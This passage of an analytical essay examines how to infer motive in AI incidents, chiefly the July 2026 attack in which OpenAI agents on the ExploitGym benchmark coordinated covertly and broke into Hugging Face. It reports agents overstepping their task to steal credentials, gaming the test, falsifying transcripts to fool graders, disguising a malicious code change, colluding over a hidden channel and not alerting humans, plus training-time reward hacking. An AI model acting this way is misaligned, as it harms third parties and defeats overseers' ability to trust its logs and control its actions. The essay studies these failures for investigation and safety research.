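The third row could describe a person who gives reckless instructions and a model that follows them unusually literally. Neither would cause much harm with a different partner, so the question of which one was responsible for the behaviour has no good answer.

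Köbis and colleagues ran a version of this test. They gave AI assistants the instructions that people had written for humans, and gave human assistants the ones written for AI. The models still followed the instructions to cheat, and many of the humans still refused, so the difference came from the assistants, not from how the instructions were worded. All four language models mostly complied, so the researchers would have missed this if they had only replaced one model with another. A behaviour may therefore come from the models even when changing the model doesn't change the behaviour.

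The test also can't distinguish a shared aim from one the person hid from the model, because in both cases removing the person removes the harm. To tell them apart, investigators would have to keep the person's requests the same and change what they tell the model about the person's purpose, for example by replaying the espionage campaign without its cover story.

Outsiders can rarely do any of this, because they would need the instructions, the exact version of the model, the tools it had and a record of what it had already seen. The person is even harder to replace. Investigators can replay someone's old messages but can't find out what that person would have written to a different model, and a suspect has little reason to help them.

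The operator of MJ Rathbun had switched between models from several companies, so no company had a full record of what the agent did. Shambaugh could still give the published personality file to a dozen current models, reject their code and count how many respond with an attack. If most did, the file would be a good explanation for the post, no matter who wrote the file. If none did, the operator's account would seem less plausible, unless the agent had been using a different version of the file that day.

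## What could be learned about motive in the 2026 Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company first had to work out what had happened from its own logs, without knowing whose agents they were. About six weeks later, outside researchers published an analysis of the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. Few other attacks let researchers compare so directly what a victim can infer about a motive with what the agents' own records add.

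### What the victim could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intruder that entered part of the company's systems, collected credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and concluded that "an autonomous AI agent system" had driven the whole attack. The log fits that conclusion well, since it contained thousands of actions across many short-lived computing environments.

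Hugging Face did not know who was responsible or which model the agents ran on. It suggested that they ran on either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both possibilities suggest that someone wanted an attack, and the company reported the incident to the police. Several motives were plausible at that stage.

| Possible motive | What fitted | What counted against it or was missing |
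|---|---|---|
| Stealing data to sell or use | The intruder reached internal datasets and took credentials | Hugging Face mentioned no ransom demand |
| Planting harmful code for others to download | The intruder had wide access to internal systems | Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or its own published software |
| Testing what AI agents can do | The agents seemed to run on software built for security research | An honest tester would normally have asked first |
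| Pursuing a task beyond what the operator wanted | The agents seemed to work without human direction | Hugging Face had no access to their instructions |

The stolen credentials did little to narrow this list, because an attacker with any of these aims would want them. Hugging Face also wrote that its analysis had separated real damage from "decoy activity". A decoy is meant to mislead, so Hugging Face was already attributing a motive by using the term. The agents' records later showed little sign of attempts to fool people, and some of the apparent decoys may have been failed or duplicated work by hundreds of agents.

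### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, which Willison (2026) picks out as a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

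According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone could have meant that OpenAI was another victim. The match between the two companies' evidence made it much more likely that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. It wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions.

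This ruled out a criminal or a foreign government as the source of the attack. But OpenAI's explanation of the motive was preliminary, and its own models were responsible. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. The Decoder reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was calling for independent investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents. On 29 July, OpenAI said that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would assess the models' behaviour.

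### A false belief about the scoring

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a different conclusion about the agents' motives. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on a shared service, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

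In each ExploitGym task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which it submits as its answer. Some tasks are impossible by mistake, because the flaw can't be used to retrieve the text. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, found one another and pooled what they knew. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without using the flaw.

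They could have submitted those answers and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had got its answer. But under the instructions, only the intended flaw counted, and the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym that led them to expect an automated scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used that flaw.

The agents therefore tried to find out how this imagined scorer worked and how to fool it. They searched Hugging Face because it might hold records of other test runs or the scorer's code. One leading coordinator also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. When other agents found no connection, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped running.

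This behaviour makes little sense for an agent that wants to pass a test unless it holds the false belief. The agents could produce correct answers by the morning of 9 July, but the main attack on Hugging Face began two days later. An observer who knew how OpenAI really scored the test, and assumed that the agents knew too, would have had to look for another goal, such as breaking into things for its own sake. The observer would then have misjudged what the agents wanted because of a mistake about what they believed, a problem similar to the ambiguity between planner and reward.

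The evidence for this belief includes what the agents told one another as well as what they wrote to themselves. They said that the scorer was strict, called an agent that had already seen its answer "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the correct answer to their own task. An agent that thought only the answer mattered would have had no reason to avoid seeing it.

Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons.

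| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records of other runs. These categories overlap, because a record of an earlier run could contain an answer and also show how the scorer had treated it. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The sampled agents also joined an attack already under way, so they may not represent the ones that started it.

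OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. That may be true of some of them, but it is a poor explanation for the attack as a whole, since the agents already had a way to produce every answer. In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass the test by cheating.

OpenAI's figures support that broader conclusion. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents with solvable tasks may have finished too soon to find the board, which would explain part of the difference. But an agent that wanted to break into things just for the sake of it would have had as much reason to do so if its task was easy.

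### The same events from outside and inside

Some of what the agents did at Hugging Face looks different once their own records are available.

| Event | What an outsider might conclude | What the agents' records add |
|---|---|---|
| Agents downloaded private files from CyberGym, a similar hacking benchmark | Someone wanted test answers, or data to train a model | Agents hoped that earlier test runs would help them understand the scorer |
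| Agents kept gaining access to more systems | Someone had a detailed plan for using them | Agents often had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful |
| Activity fell sharply on 12 July | The attacker had what it wanted, or was lying low | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once, probably because something external ended their runs |
| An agent described a harmful code change as temporary diagnostics | Someone was disguising an attack | This was one of the few clear signs of an agent trying to mislead people |

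The benchmark files were probably an outsider's best clue. Someone who noticed that the intruder kept looking for hacking tests could have guessed that it wanted to do well on one, which is close to OpenAI's first explanation. But an outsider could not have learned from Hugging Face's logs that the agents were wrong about how OpenAI scored their test.

The sudden stop on 12 July also prevented investigators from gathering useful evidence. If the agents wanted only to pass, we would expect them to submit their answers and leave Hugging Face alone once they thought they could fool the scorer. Most were probably shut down before they had the chance, so nobody knows whether they would have done this.

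### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and found none that had concluded it was allowed. They sampled only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it is unclear how many agents thought about the question at all. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

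Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many seemed to want to help the others as well as themselves. They shared discoveries that brought them no obvious benefit, and some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances. One agent with a large budget left for its task agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn about the scorer.

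Many of the volunteers thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose, so their volunteering is weaker evidence of altruism than it appears. The agent with the large budget reasoned that the value of carrying on was "maybe already near zero". By contrast, the agent that first proposed these experiments set one up for itself, then cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer because the experiment might have made it fail. These cases suggest that some agents helped others mainly when doing so seemed to do little harm to their own task.

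The agents' training may also explain their behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, so the model may have treated requests on the message board much like instructions. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, which the website did not allow. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

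This suggests where the agents' willingness to attack came from, which is separate from what they hoped to gain at Hugging Face. An agent can want to pass a test because it was told to, and be willing to break into a company because training rewarded similar behaviour.

A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of what the investigators paraphrased as "huge ethical risks", but it kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, saying this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The agent that planned to send the email accepted the veto.

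The agent behind that veto had also found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data from the company's servers. The veto shows that the agent had some limits, though they did not stop it from helping with the attack. Its wish to pass the test would not, by itself, predict the veto.

No agent tried to alert a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it.

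### How far the evidence can be trusted

The agents had falsified some of the records that the investigators were reading, to make cheating look legitimate to the scorer. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out larger falsifications that were harder to detect. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is consistent with the false entries only if those logs differ from the transcripts that the investigators received.

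The false entries make it harder to reconstruct what the agents did than to find out why they did it. They concerned actions and their results, and a search for agents trying to manipulate their own chain of thought found none. Some agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning, which makes it less likely that they wrote it to deceive the scorer. Their reasoning could still be incomplete or self-justifying, as any chain of thought can be.

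The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access, and the model produced well over a thousand pages. Its analysis was often written from the point of view of the agents it was studying. For example, its description of the code change disguised as diagnostics did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive.

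Wijk and colleagues anticipated this concern. They explained that people could not have read so much material in the time available, and that they checked what they could by hand. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A bias in the agents' favour would matter most for the findings that make the agents look better, such as their wish to help one another and their apparent lack of interest in deceiving people. It is less likely to have produced the finding about the scorer, which appears in messages that the agents sent before anyone was investigating them.

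Critics objected that the investigation was not really independent. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the seven questions the investigation would cover, and it could remove any unpublished information. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not study the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

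The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They stood by their findings, but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions.

More access improved the investigation. Platformer describes a 91-page report based on six days of work, although OpenAI had originally planned for two days. The investigators' early set of about 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After OpenAI let them return twice and supplied more data, they identified the likely author for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages. They discovered the successful falsifications only during the last visit.

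The critics are right that the report cannot resolve the questions OpenAI excluded. Their objection is weaker against the finding about the scorer, because that finding contradicts OpenAI's own explanation and would be surprising if OpenAI had steered the investigation towards its preferred motive.

A more serious gap is that nobody could question the main research model or run it again, because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. This prevented the counterfactual tests and resampling that Anthropic used to study its own incidents. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The experiments suggest the behaviour depends heavily on the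 setting, but they don't test the agents' belief about the scorer.

Researchers could test motive directly by truthfully telling agents that only the answer counts, giving them the correct answer to an impossible task, and seeing whether they submit it or keep looking for ways into other systems. This could still be tried with GPT-5.6 Sol, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.
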